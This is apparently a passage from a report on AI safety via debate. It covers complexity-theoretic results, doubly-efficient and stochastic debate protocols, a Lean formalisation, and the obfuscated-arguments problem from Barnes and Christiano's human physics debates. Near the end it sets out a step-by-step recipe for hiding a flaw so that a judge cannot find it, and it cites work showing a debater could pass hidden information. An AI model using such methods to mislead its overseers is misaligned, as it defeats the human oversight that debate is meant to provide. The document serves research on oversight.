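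To show that every problem in PSPACE/poly has a small DQC, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply pointing to the judge's own reasoning:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length.
2. A polynomial-time judge would now read the transcript and compute a verdict. That computation is a circuit with some polynomial number of gates, m.
3. The judge doesn't run the circuit. Alice writes out the value of every gate instead.
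4. Bob points to one gate, and the judge checks it by reading log₂(m) + 3 bits.

Because m is a fixed power of n, log₂(m) is a constant multiple of log₂(n).

For the converse, suppose a judge reads at most a·log₂(n) bits, for a constant a. By the counting argument, there are fewer than nᵃ positions the judge might read. The debaters can skip any round that contains none of them. An honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent to the skipped round and continues as if the opponent had given it. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and a polynomial-size table can list what the judge reads next and how the judge rules. With that table as advice, the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

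Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum, and the upper limit depends on the power of n in the gate count of the circuit in step 2. If the circuit has n³ gates, the limit is 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the input.

The theorem also links debate to circuit lower bounds, one of the hardest areas of complexity theory. A circuit lower bound is a proof that every circuit for a problem needs at least a certain number of gates. The strongest bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, which Iwama and Morizumi published in 2002. If someone proved that a problem in NP has a DQC of at least log₂(n) + 6, the upper limit of log₂(s) + 3 would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates. This suggests that theorists will find it hard to prove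 that any familiar problem forces the judge to read much more than the minimum.

An older theorem appears to contradict the lower limit, but it counts the bits the judge reads differently. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, showed that a judge who flips O(log n) coins can decide any problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. Their judge can also read the whole question without those bits being counted, whereas DQC counts them. Their debaters must also write their statements in a special algebraic code, which lets a few random spot checks expose a false argument. Such codes cause problems when the reasoning involves human judgement.

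### Why the theorems must survive a black box

A theorem relativises if it remains true when the computation, the debaters and the judge can all query the same oracle, such as the human-judgement oracle. A theorem that does not relativise is of little use for debates about human judgements.

The best-known theorem that fails is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that an interactive proof with a single prover can settle. Since one prover can already settle every problem in PSPACE, the second debater seems unnecessary. But the theorem's proof replaces logic with arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but the judge can also put in other numbers. With x = 5 and y = 3, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. These values have no logical meaning, but they help the judge catch lies because two different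 polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. A prover who substitutes a false polynomial will therefore probably give a wrong value at a random point.

An oracle breaks this method because it accepts only strings of 0s and 1s. For example, a person can say whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, but the question has no answer if one of the bits encoding it is replaced by 5. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, recount that if coin flips determine the oracle's answers, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. The PCP theorem, which states that a judge can check a suitably encoded proof of any NP statement by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits, also fails when there is an oracle.

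Debate doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Suppose one clause of the quantified formula depends on the oracle's answer for the string xyz. Alice and Bob choose their bits as before, and the judge then makes one ordinary oracle query. Russell and Sundaram confirm that debate equals PSPACE for every oracle, provided the judge may read the whole debate. Bob's incentive to steer towards a losing branch for Alice replaces the random points used in the single-prover proof. This is why the theory uses two competing debaters, although *How to Avoid Debate* presents single-prover proofs for oracles or computations with special structure.

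The same contrast holds for NEXP. Two provers who cannot communicate can convince a judge of any true claim in NEXP even if they are colluding, but the proof of this result also relies on arithmetic and fails with an oracle. Cross-examination of competing debaters still works with an oracle, because the judge only compares a few answers and may consult the oracle while doing so.

The logarithmic limit on reading is more fragile. Russell and Sundaram prove that, with a random oracle, debate falls short of PSPACE if the judge can read only nᵏ bits, for any fixed k. Their proof uses oracle questions of length n²ᵏ, which are too long for the judge to read, so the debaters cannot tell the judge which question to ask. The judge in the DQC theorem can check a gate by reading very little because the gate has two inputs of one bit each. A question for a person may be a page long, and the judge has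 to read all of it. If the disputed step contains a question of L bits, the total is about log₂(s) + L bits, with log₂(s) for the search through the transcript and L for the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the judge's reading limit.

### What "unlimited" hides

All these theorems keep the judge's work small by leaving the difficult computation to the debaters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits important considerations, including the limits on what real AI systems can compute. In the three-variable formula, Bob could easily see that y = 0 was the only winning reply to x = 0. In a formula with 100 variables, he may have to explore an enormous number of continuations to choose a single bit. The theorem still guarantees that an honest debater can win, because a winning reply exists and Bob, with unlimited computing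 power, can find it.

In the network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, this assumption can hide an enormous amount of computation. Suppose Alice's colouring goes wrong at only one link. The judge can quickly compare the two colours, but Bob must first find the link. If he has no better method than checking links one by one, a computer checking a billion billion links per second could take about 40,000 years. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore requires the honest debater's strategy to be computationally efficient, and examines how obfuscated arguments can make this difficult.

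## Debate in which honesty takes only feasible computation

If an honest Bob must search a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points for one bad link, he will lose in practice, even though a winning move exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023; published at ICML 2024) presents rules under which the honest debater doesn't need this kind of search. That debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

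### Efficient for the honest side and for the judge

A debate protocol consists of the judge's rules and an honest strategy for each debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues track three costs: the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the human-judgement oracle. They call a protocol doubly efficient if it meets three conditions:

- The honest debaters run in polynomial time.
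- The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the problem and the length of one oracle question.
- The number of oracle questions grows more slowly than the length of the problem, and ideally stays constant.

The protocol must also satisfy completeness and soundness when the honest side has limited time and its opponent has unlimited time. Irving and colleagues had hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. This requirement turns that hope into a property of the protocol that theorists can try to prove.

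The definition also matters for training. The judge's rules turn each question into a zero-sum game in which Alice's expected reward is the probability that the judge accepts her claim, and Bob's is the probability that the judge rejects it. In a doubly-efficient protocol, the debater with the correct answer always has a strategy that takes only feasible computation and earns more than half the reward on average. Training isn't guaranteed to find this strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise an honest debater only "if training succeeds".

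### When every question has one answer

The first two theorems assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Let M be the agreed set of instructions, T the number of steps it takes, S the number of bits of memory it uses, and l the length of one oracle question. The first theorem uses bisection, the second uses pointing, and the honest side always wins in both.

| Method | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle questions |
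|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Pointing | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

Alice runs M once and keeps the results. In bisection, Bob reruns only the stretch still in dispute, which halves each round, so his total stays within about 2T steps. The extra factor of log T comes from recording M's current position, which takes about log₂(T) bits and makes each step slower to simulate. The O(1) in the last column is a constant, which here is one.

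Suppose M takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), uses 10,000 bits of memory and asks people questions of 1,000 bits each. Ignoring constant factors, a judge using bisection goes through 20 midpoints of 10,000 bits each, or 200,000 bits in all. With pointing, the judge looks up about 1,000 bits of the transcript, each with a 20-bit address, which comes to about 20,000 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the pointing theorem for debates "with cross-examination". They define this to mean that anyone may question separate copies of a debater and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript. Pointing requires only the selective reading, but the separate copies become useful when human answers vary.

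Single-prover protocols do worse than debate on both memory and generality. For a computation with S bits of memory, the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes time proportional to S² times a power of log T, and nobody knows whether the S² can be reduced to S. The protocol also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work for computations that consult people.

The gap is widest when the result depends on every judgement. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,000 answers are "yes". One false answer flips the result, so a judge with one untrusted prover would have to check all 1,000. *How to Avoid Debate* credits Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with proving that, for this reason, single-prover proofs cannot cover every computation with an oracle. With two debaters, Bob points to the false answer and the judge checks only that one.

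*How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover proofs for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change, so the judge can check a random sample. The paper's objection to debate is that it needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Equal ability matters less for the theorems here, since an honest debater who can run M beats even an unlimited opponent. But the theorems still give no protection if both debaters lie.

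### When people disagree

People give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with a stochastic oracle, which in effect picks a random person each time and returns that person's answer. Each question then has a probability of getting a "yes", and so does the whole computation. The correct answer to the original question is "yes" if M outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3, and "no" if the probability is below 1/3. The theorem doesn't cover questions where the probability falls in between.

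Simple pointing fails here. If three quarters of people would call a study flawed, both "flawed" and "not flawed" are legitimate entries in the transcript, so Bob cannot show that either is an error. Alice could choose whichever suited her at every step, as in the earlier example of 100 coin flips that all come up heads.

The remedy is to make her state the odds and then take the outcome out of her hands. For each step:

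1. Alice states p, the probability that the entry should be "yes", given the transcript so far.
2. A fresh copy of Alice and a fresh copy of Bob each name a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The debaters add the two and drop any whole-number part. If the result is at most p, the entry is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
3. Bob can accept the step or stop the debate.
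4. If he stops it, the judge puts the question for that step to r people and works out the share who answer "yes". Alice loses if that share differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.

If Bob never stops the debate, the final entry of the transcript is the verdict. The numbers r and d depend on how sensitive the computation is to small errors. When a step follows mechanically from earlier entries, p should be 0 or 1, and the judge can carry out the step without asking anyone.

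Suppose p is 0.75 and the copies name 0.9 and 0.6. The sum is 1.5, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.5, so the entry is "yes". One honest debater is enough to make this coin toss fair, because adding any fixed amount to a uniformly random number and wrapping around at 1 gives another uniformly random number. Alice can therefore influence the outcome only through p, which Bob can challenge.

### The caffeine review as a debate

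Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the protocol to their review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's plan has four parts:

1. Search for studies of caffeine consumption and learning in college students.
2. Keep the studies that have no clear methodological flaws and are randomised trials measuring final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
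4. Look for the sources of those differences.

This plan is M. Alice carries it out and lists everything relevant at each step, such as the passages that explain why she included a study. Suppose she wants to exclude a study as flawed. She must state the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it, and she says 3/4. Bob thinks this is wrong and stops the debate. The judge asks people about that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

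At the lowest review sensitivity considered below, "close enough" means between about 74.83% and 75.17%. Alice can choose any number she expects will pass. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she could use this freedom to convey hidden information without losing the debate.

### How errors of size 1/T add up

No finite sample can check a probability exactly, so the judge has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can exploit this at every step.

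Suppose a plan asks for 1,024 judgements and outputs "yes" if at least one of them finds a flaw. None of them would find one, so the correct answer is "no". Alice claims "yes" and says each judgement has a 1/1,024 chance of finding a flaw. Each probability is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be within the judge's tolerance in the caffeine example. Yet the chance that at least one coin toss comes out as "flaw" is about 63%. An error of about 1/T at each of T steps can therefore make the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

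Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by limiting how sensitive the computation can be. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle, which we can think of as a population with slightly different opinions. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every O′,

|P(M outputs 1 with O) − P(M outputs 1 with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a "yes" to any single question. If no probability moves by more than one percentage point, the final probability moves by less than K percentage points.

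A computation that picks one person at random and reports that person's answer has a sensitivity, K, of about 1. In the plan that looks for any flaw among 1,024 judgements, K is about 1,024. This is close to the largest K possible for its T, since K is never more than a constant times T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that small errors barely affect the average of many people's answers but can easily change whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each of 1,024 answers has a 1/1,024 chance of being misrecorded, the recorded answers correctly show whether that number is odd only about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. They argue that computing such a fragile quantity is almost meaningless, because any real survey contains errors at this rate.

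That is convincing for surveys but less so for their own example of a contract in which every passage has to be right. Checking such a contract is a meaningful task, and it resembles the search for any flaw among 1,024 judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. If people lean clearly one way on each passage, this makes the individual results nearly certain, and small shifts in opinion no longer affect the outcome.

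When opinion is evenly split, the outcome of a majority vote over T such judgements has a K of about 0.8√T. The theorem offers a real saving only if K grows more slowly than √T, so taking a majority doesn't help in this case.

The judge also has to know K in advance, because the tolerance depends on it. Nobody has measured K for something like the caffeine review. If the review ends with a verdict on whether the effect is significant, and the evidence is close to the threshold, one doubtful study could decide the verdict.

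### Why the honest side wins

The rules set d to 150K, rounded up. If every probability Alice states is within 1/d of the truth, the transcript has the same distribution as an honest run of M with a population whose answer probabilities differ from the real ones by less than 1/d. By the Lipschitz condition, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

Now suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. At each step he makes his own estimate by simulating many human answers, and he stops the debate if Alice's number differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. What happens next depends on the size of her error:

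- If it is at least 3/(4d), Bob almost certainly stops the debate, and the judge rules against Alice at least 98% of the time.
- If it is less than 3/(8d), Bob will rarely stop the debate, but an error this small does little harm.
- If it falls between the two, Bob might do either. If he stops the debate, the judge will very probably side with him. If he doesn't, the error is still below 1/d.

Alice therefore gains little from lying, whatever size of lie she chooses. Her total chance of winning is at most

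1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is the chance that an honest run of M outputs "yes" by luck, the second is the effect of tolerated errors, and the last two cover unlucky samples. A similar calculation shows that an honest Alice with a true claim wins more than 3/5 of the time.

The honest debaters take O(K²T log T) time, while the judge takes O(K² + l log T) time and asks O(K²) questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides summarised the number of questions as "only O(1) queries to human judgement", which is accurate when K is constant.

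### Twenty million opinions

The paper prints the number of people the judge must ask:

r = 192 × d² × log 100.

The logarithm is natural and equals about 4.605. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. Since r grows with the square of K, K = 2 requires about 80 million answers and K = 10 about two billion. In the caffeine review with K = 1, the judge would ask 20 million people whether one study has a clear flaw.

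T doesn't appear in the formula because the judge examines one step per debate and has to measure only one probability accurately, however long the chain is. An honest debater has to be accurate at every step, so the number of samples it needs per step grows with T, though slowly. These samples are simulated answers, which take only computing power to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have each honest debater draw 192 × d² × log(100T) of them per step. For K = 1, that is about 50 million for a chain of 1,024 steps and 80 million for a chain of a million.

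A simpler way to use human answers is to carry out the plan and put every question to a real person. That takes at most T answers and gives the correct result more than 2/3 of the time, a slightly better guarantee than the debate offers. With the printed constants, a disputed debate therefore saves human effort only when the plan calls for more than about 20 million answers. Debates that Bob never stops need no human answers, so the average number per debate could be much lower.

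The paper's constants are not optimised, and r can be made much smaller. Setting d to 150K limits the effect of tolerated errors to 1/150, which is far less than the gap of 1/6 between 2/3 and one half. If we set d to 15K instead, r falls to about 200,000, and the same inequalities still give an honest Alice about a 57% chance of winning and an honest Bob about 54%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that is sharper than the bound in the paper, reduces r by a further factor of six, to about 33,000, which is still a lot of opinions for one training example.

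The accuracy required of the honest debater may be harder to fix. With the printed constants and K = 1, the proof requires an honest Alice to predict public opinion to within 1/1,200, or about a twelfth of a percentage point. If she says 75% when the truth is 76%, Bob can stop the debate and will very probably win, even though her prediction was excellent and made in good faith. Even with d = 15, the proof allows her an error of only about 0.8 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

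So the theory's claim that debate needs very little human judgement holds best when people agree. The judge then asks only one question, however sensitive the result is to individual judgements.

### A proof that a computer has checked

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out the theorem for noisy judgements in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from copies of the debaters, and uses different constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

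*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the code, lists what the proof covers. The proof establishes that the honest side wins often enough. It measures running time only by counting oracle queries, and it leaves out memory. The theorem is slightly stronger because it assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which has to hold only for the input under debate rather than for every possible input.

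In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) told other Lean users that the theorem was fairly simple and called the paper "just a baby step". The announcement listed completeness and soundness as 3/5 each. Irving explained in a reply that these were probabilities of success and only needed to exceed one half. Soundness is 3/5 in the Lean version but 2/5 in the paper because the Lean version states it as honest Bob's chance of winning.

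The Lean proof makes a mathematical error very unlikely, but it does not establish whether human opinions behave like independent random draws or whether a real task has a small K.

### When the AI system proposes the plan

So far the researcher has supplied the plan. More often, a user will want the AI system to come up with one. The researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning, and request a plan for finding out, a justification of each part, and the result.

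Complexity theorists call a proposed solution of this kind a witness. The protocol needs only one extra move, in which Alice states her witness w before the debate begins. Here w is the plan together with its justification. The instructions M now have two parts:

1. Go through the plan and its justification, and check that every step is clearly correct.
2. Carry out the plan.

Alice and Bob then debate M's output as before. They use pointing if human answers are fixed and the coin-tossing protocol if they vary. Bob can attack the choice of method as well as its execution. For example, he might argue that six weeks is too short to measure learning, and the judge would rule on that one point of the justification.

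The guarantees and the judge's workload carry over, but the theorem assumes the honest debaters already have a valid witness. Their running time includes defending a plan but not finding it. This matches the way people often work, since a good plan can be hard to think of and easy to defend. But if finding the plan takes more computation than Alice has, she will lose a debate she could in theory have won.

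The witness can also be a finished product, such as the text of a law. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by putting a few key phrases in bills that legislators passed without understanding them. In a debate, an opponent with equal legal skill would look for the phrases a drafter like Moses had inserted, so the lawyers judging the debate would not have to read the whole bill. Alice, however, would have to justify every clause.

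### The whole argument must be written down

In all of these protocols, the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation because a complete argument exists that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up the exponentially long chains of the original theory so that their protocols work with debaters that could exist.

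*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that AI reasoning should always have a version that people could check. The thesis is the widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, then steps that people can judge should be able to reproduce whatever the AI system did, with only a polynomial increase in length.

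A polynomial increase can still make an argument impractically long. If an AI system solves a problem in 10,000 steps and the version for people takes the cube of that, the version for people has a trillion steps. The theorem still guarantees that honesty is efficient, but only relative to the length of the trillion-step argument. The post gives the example of a model that has learned fast rules of thumb from its training data. The model can apply such a rule quickly, but a full justification might be as long as the training dataset.

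Alice can instead write the short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose her short argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take 1,000 smaller steps. The full argument would have a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000 if she expands a single step. With more levels, the fraction she has to write shrinks quickly. But Bob has to choose which step to dispute before anyone has written out the details, and he may know that one of the 1,000 is false without being able to tell which.

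## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

If Bob knows that an argument is false but cannot tell where it goes wrong, he has to guess which step to dispute. If he picks a sound step, the judge finds nothing wrong with it and Alice wins. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often put an honest one in this position by building an obfuscated argument, in which only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

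The problem attacks the premise that an honest Bob can find the false step. The other four premises may all hold.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano then observed that people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

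### The factoring example

A computer can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. One simple test uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 must be composite, but the calculation doesn't produce the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and takes well under a second on numbers with hundreds of digits.

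Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime. This is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Bob runs the test and knows that the number is composite. Alice says that it is prime, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false, but not which.

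Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version with more pieces, in which Alice divides the possible factors into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. When Bob disputes an interval, she divides it into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. She only needs to cover numbers up to the square root of the number being tested, because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. For 91, she could use the intervals 2–5 and 6–9, and Bob would immediately see that the second contains the factor 7.

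For RSA-2048, the range contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. If Alice halves it each round, 1,024 rounds lead to a single number, which the judge can check by division. If Bob could reliably pick the half containing the factor, he would have a fast way to factor RSA-2048. Every false claim still has a false half, but Bob has no feasible way to calculate which half that is, whereas in the prime-counting dispute he could calculate the midpoint himself.

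The example depends on factoring being hard for ordinary computers, which is still the accepted view, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method. The factoring record is RSA-896, a 270-digit number that an Anthropic researcher factored in September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the record to coordinating more computing power, not to a new algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged RSA-2048 still out of reach. In November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose remarks had set off the speculation, rejected the claim that anyone had a practical one (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026).

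There is now more reason to doubt that factoring is hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had already concluded from a US government warning that the problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which don't rely on factoring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he wrote that RSA encryption, which does rely on factoring, "might" be fine for the time being. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing on the discovery and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. If factoring turns out to be easy, this example fails, but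 obfuscated arguments can be built without factoring.

### Why guessing fails

Suppose Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and splits each subclaim the same way down to depth d. Suppose also that exactly one subclaim at each level is false. The tree then has q^d steps at the bottom, called leaves, and one of them is false.

If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he picks the false subclaim with probability 1/q in the first round. If he succeeds, he has the same chance in the next round. If he ever picks a true subclaim, the flaw is in a part of the tree that the debate will never reach. His chance of ending at the false leaf is therefore

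(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^d.

With ten subclaims at each of six levels, Bob has a one in a million chance of reaching the flaw by guessing. Repeating the debate doesn't help much, because he would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of reaching it. Checking the bottom-level subclaims one by one would be faster, at 500,000 checks on average, so narrowing the dispute saves no work. If the judge's verdict is the training signal, Alice also earns almost exactly the same reward for a false answer as for a true one.

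Guessing works much better when an argument can fail only if it has many flaws. If the conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, checking 44 random leaves finds a false one about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues later worked out exactly how this robustness limits what debate can check.

### People debating physics

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate with people in place of AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. Barnes and colleagues wanted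 judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

The debaters included research collaborators and paid contractors. The judges came from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, and at first many of them were careless or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then added a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the puzzles would be hard for the judges.

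The team kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions, exploiting ambiguous words or making true claims with misleading implications. In the later format, each debater supported an answer with subquestions and their answers, and the opponent could answer those subquestions differently. One disagreement became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

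Debaters could also give probabilities, which required a new way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for stating the true probability. They also let later answers depend on earlier ones. An honest debater who knew that claim A or B was false, but not which, could give A a 50% chance and say that B was certainly false if A was true. Bob can use this to state exactly what he knows about an obfuscated argument, but it doesn't help him find the flaw.

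Barnes and Christiano drew the arguments as trees in which each node was a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. In a dishonest tree, the dishonest answers below a node were supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. The argument failed if they didn't imply it, or if one of the dishonest answers was plainly worse than the honest alternative. The examples covered the iceberg puzzle, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers found no easy way to locate the flaws without reading every node. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

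Barnes and Christiano then drew two honest trees for comparison. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at the leaves, where the largest gap was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

A calculation shows why the judge needs so much confidence. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score, a common rule of the kind they used, the honest debater is ahead only if the judge is about 98.9% sure the claim is true. Yet the judge cannot ignore small doubts, because 17 independent claims at 96% each have only a 50% chance of all being true.

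Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. Its author expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one of the nodes, because it might be hard to find a Wikipedia quotation that supported it. The honest debater would then have had to restructure that part of the argument.

These experiments are good evidence that people can build such arguments, but weaker evidence of how often the arguments would succeed. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, but they gave no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The tactic also appeared in free-form debates, where its value was less clear because dishonest debaters had many other ways to confuse the judge.

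### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for constructing an obfuscated argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it.
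4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.

The debater then repeats this for the new claims. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the opponent has let so many useful false claims pass that a false answer is easy to defend.

Formal logic gives an exact version that doesn't depend on factoring. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either debater can tell, and claims both A and "A implies F". "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true.

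She can split each claim again with two more uncertain statements, B and C. She supports A by claiming "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". She supports "A implies F" in the same way, using C. Writing ⇒ for "implies", we get four possibilities:

| Truth of A | Truth of B or C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
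| A is true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After d rounds of splitting there are 2^d claims, each equally likely to contain the flaw.

This shows how easily one error can be spread thinly over a large argument, but the resulting argument is not very persuasive. A could be completely unrelated to F, and a judge might reasonably ask why it came up. The recipe for ordinary language therefore requires subclaims that are relevant and sound honest. Finding them takes skill, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that people might not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI systems could use it.

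### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano's most serious claim is that an obfuscated argument can look almost the same to the judge as an honest one. Compare two debates. In one, Alice defends a true conclusion with a long, correct argument, and a dishonest Bob says there is a mistake in it somewhere. In the other, Alice defends a false conclusion with an obfuscated argument, and an honest Bob says the same thing. The claim that the judge cannot tell these debates apart has four premises:

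1. Bob makes the same objection in both. He says that each step has a small chance of being wrong, that the whole argument probably fails, and that he can't say where.
2. Checking a few steps gives the same result in both. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and almost every step of the obfuscated one is.
3. Both arguments are long and conjunctive, meaning that a mistake in any of many places could make the whole argument fail.
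4. Bob cannot convince the judge that Alice's argument is one in which a mistake would be hard to find, or that her own objections to his argument should have turned up a mistake by now.

If all four premises hold, a judge who accepts every argument that survives a debate will accept obfuscated ones, so soundness fails. The judge could instead reject every long argument that someone doubts, but would then reject honest ones, so completeness would fail.

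The second premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose an obfuscated argument has one false step in a million. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is honest rather than obfuscated, then checks a random step and finds it correct, should raise that confidence only to 50.000025%. The first premise is also easy to satisfy, because a dishonest Bob can always express vague doubts.

Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the subject. The honest physics trees support the third, at least for explanations aimed at people who know little physics. The fourth fails if an honest debater can explain why one argument is easier to check than another. Sometimes there is no such explanation, or the debater doesn't know it. A debater may also have an intuition from many examples that it can't justify to the judge.

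### Proposed ways to tell them apart

The judge probably could tell the difference in the factoring case. Bob can explain that finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test should be much easier than finding a factor of RSA-2048. If Alice has looked for a mistake in his proof and found none, that is evidence for the proof, but Bob's failure to find a factor is not evidence for her claim. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't expect factoring to cause trouble for debate. They think realistic arguments are harder to tell apart, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

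An honest debater's argument may differ from the way the debater actually reached the conclusion, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. For example, an expert may see the answer to a physics puzzle through a shortcut that comes from experience. To convince a judge who lacks that experience, the expert has to justify the shortcut or construct a longer argument without it. Judges also can't distrust an argument just because it is long and complicated, since the honest argument may be too.

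One reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but doubted that it would always work. An expert who has solved many physics problems might call an argument obfuscated because its approach feels messy and another feels clean. Debate is poorly suited to checking this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in data rather than a series of steps.

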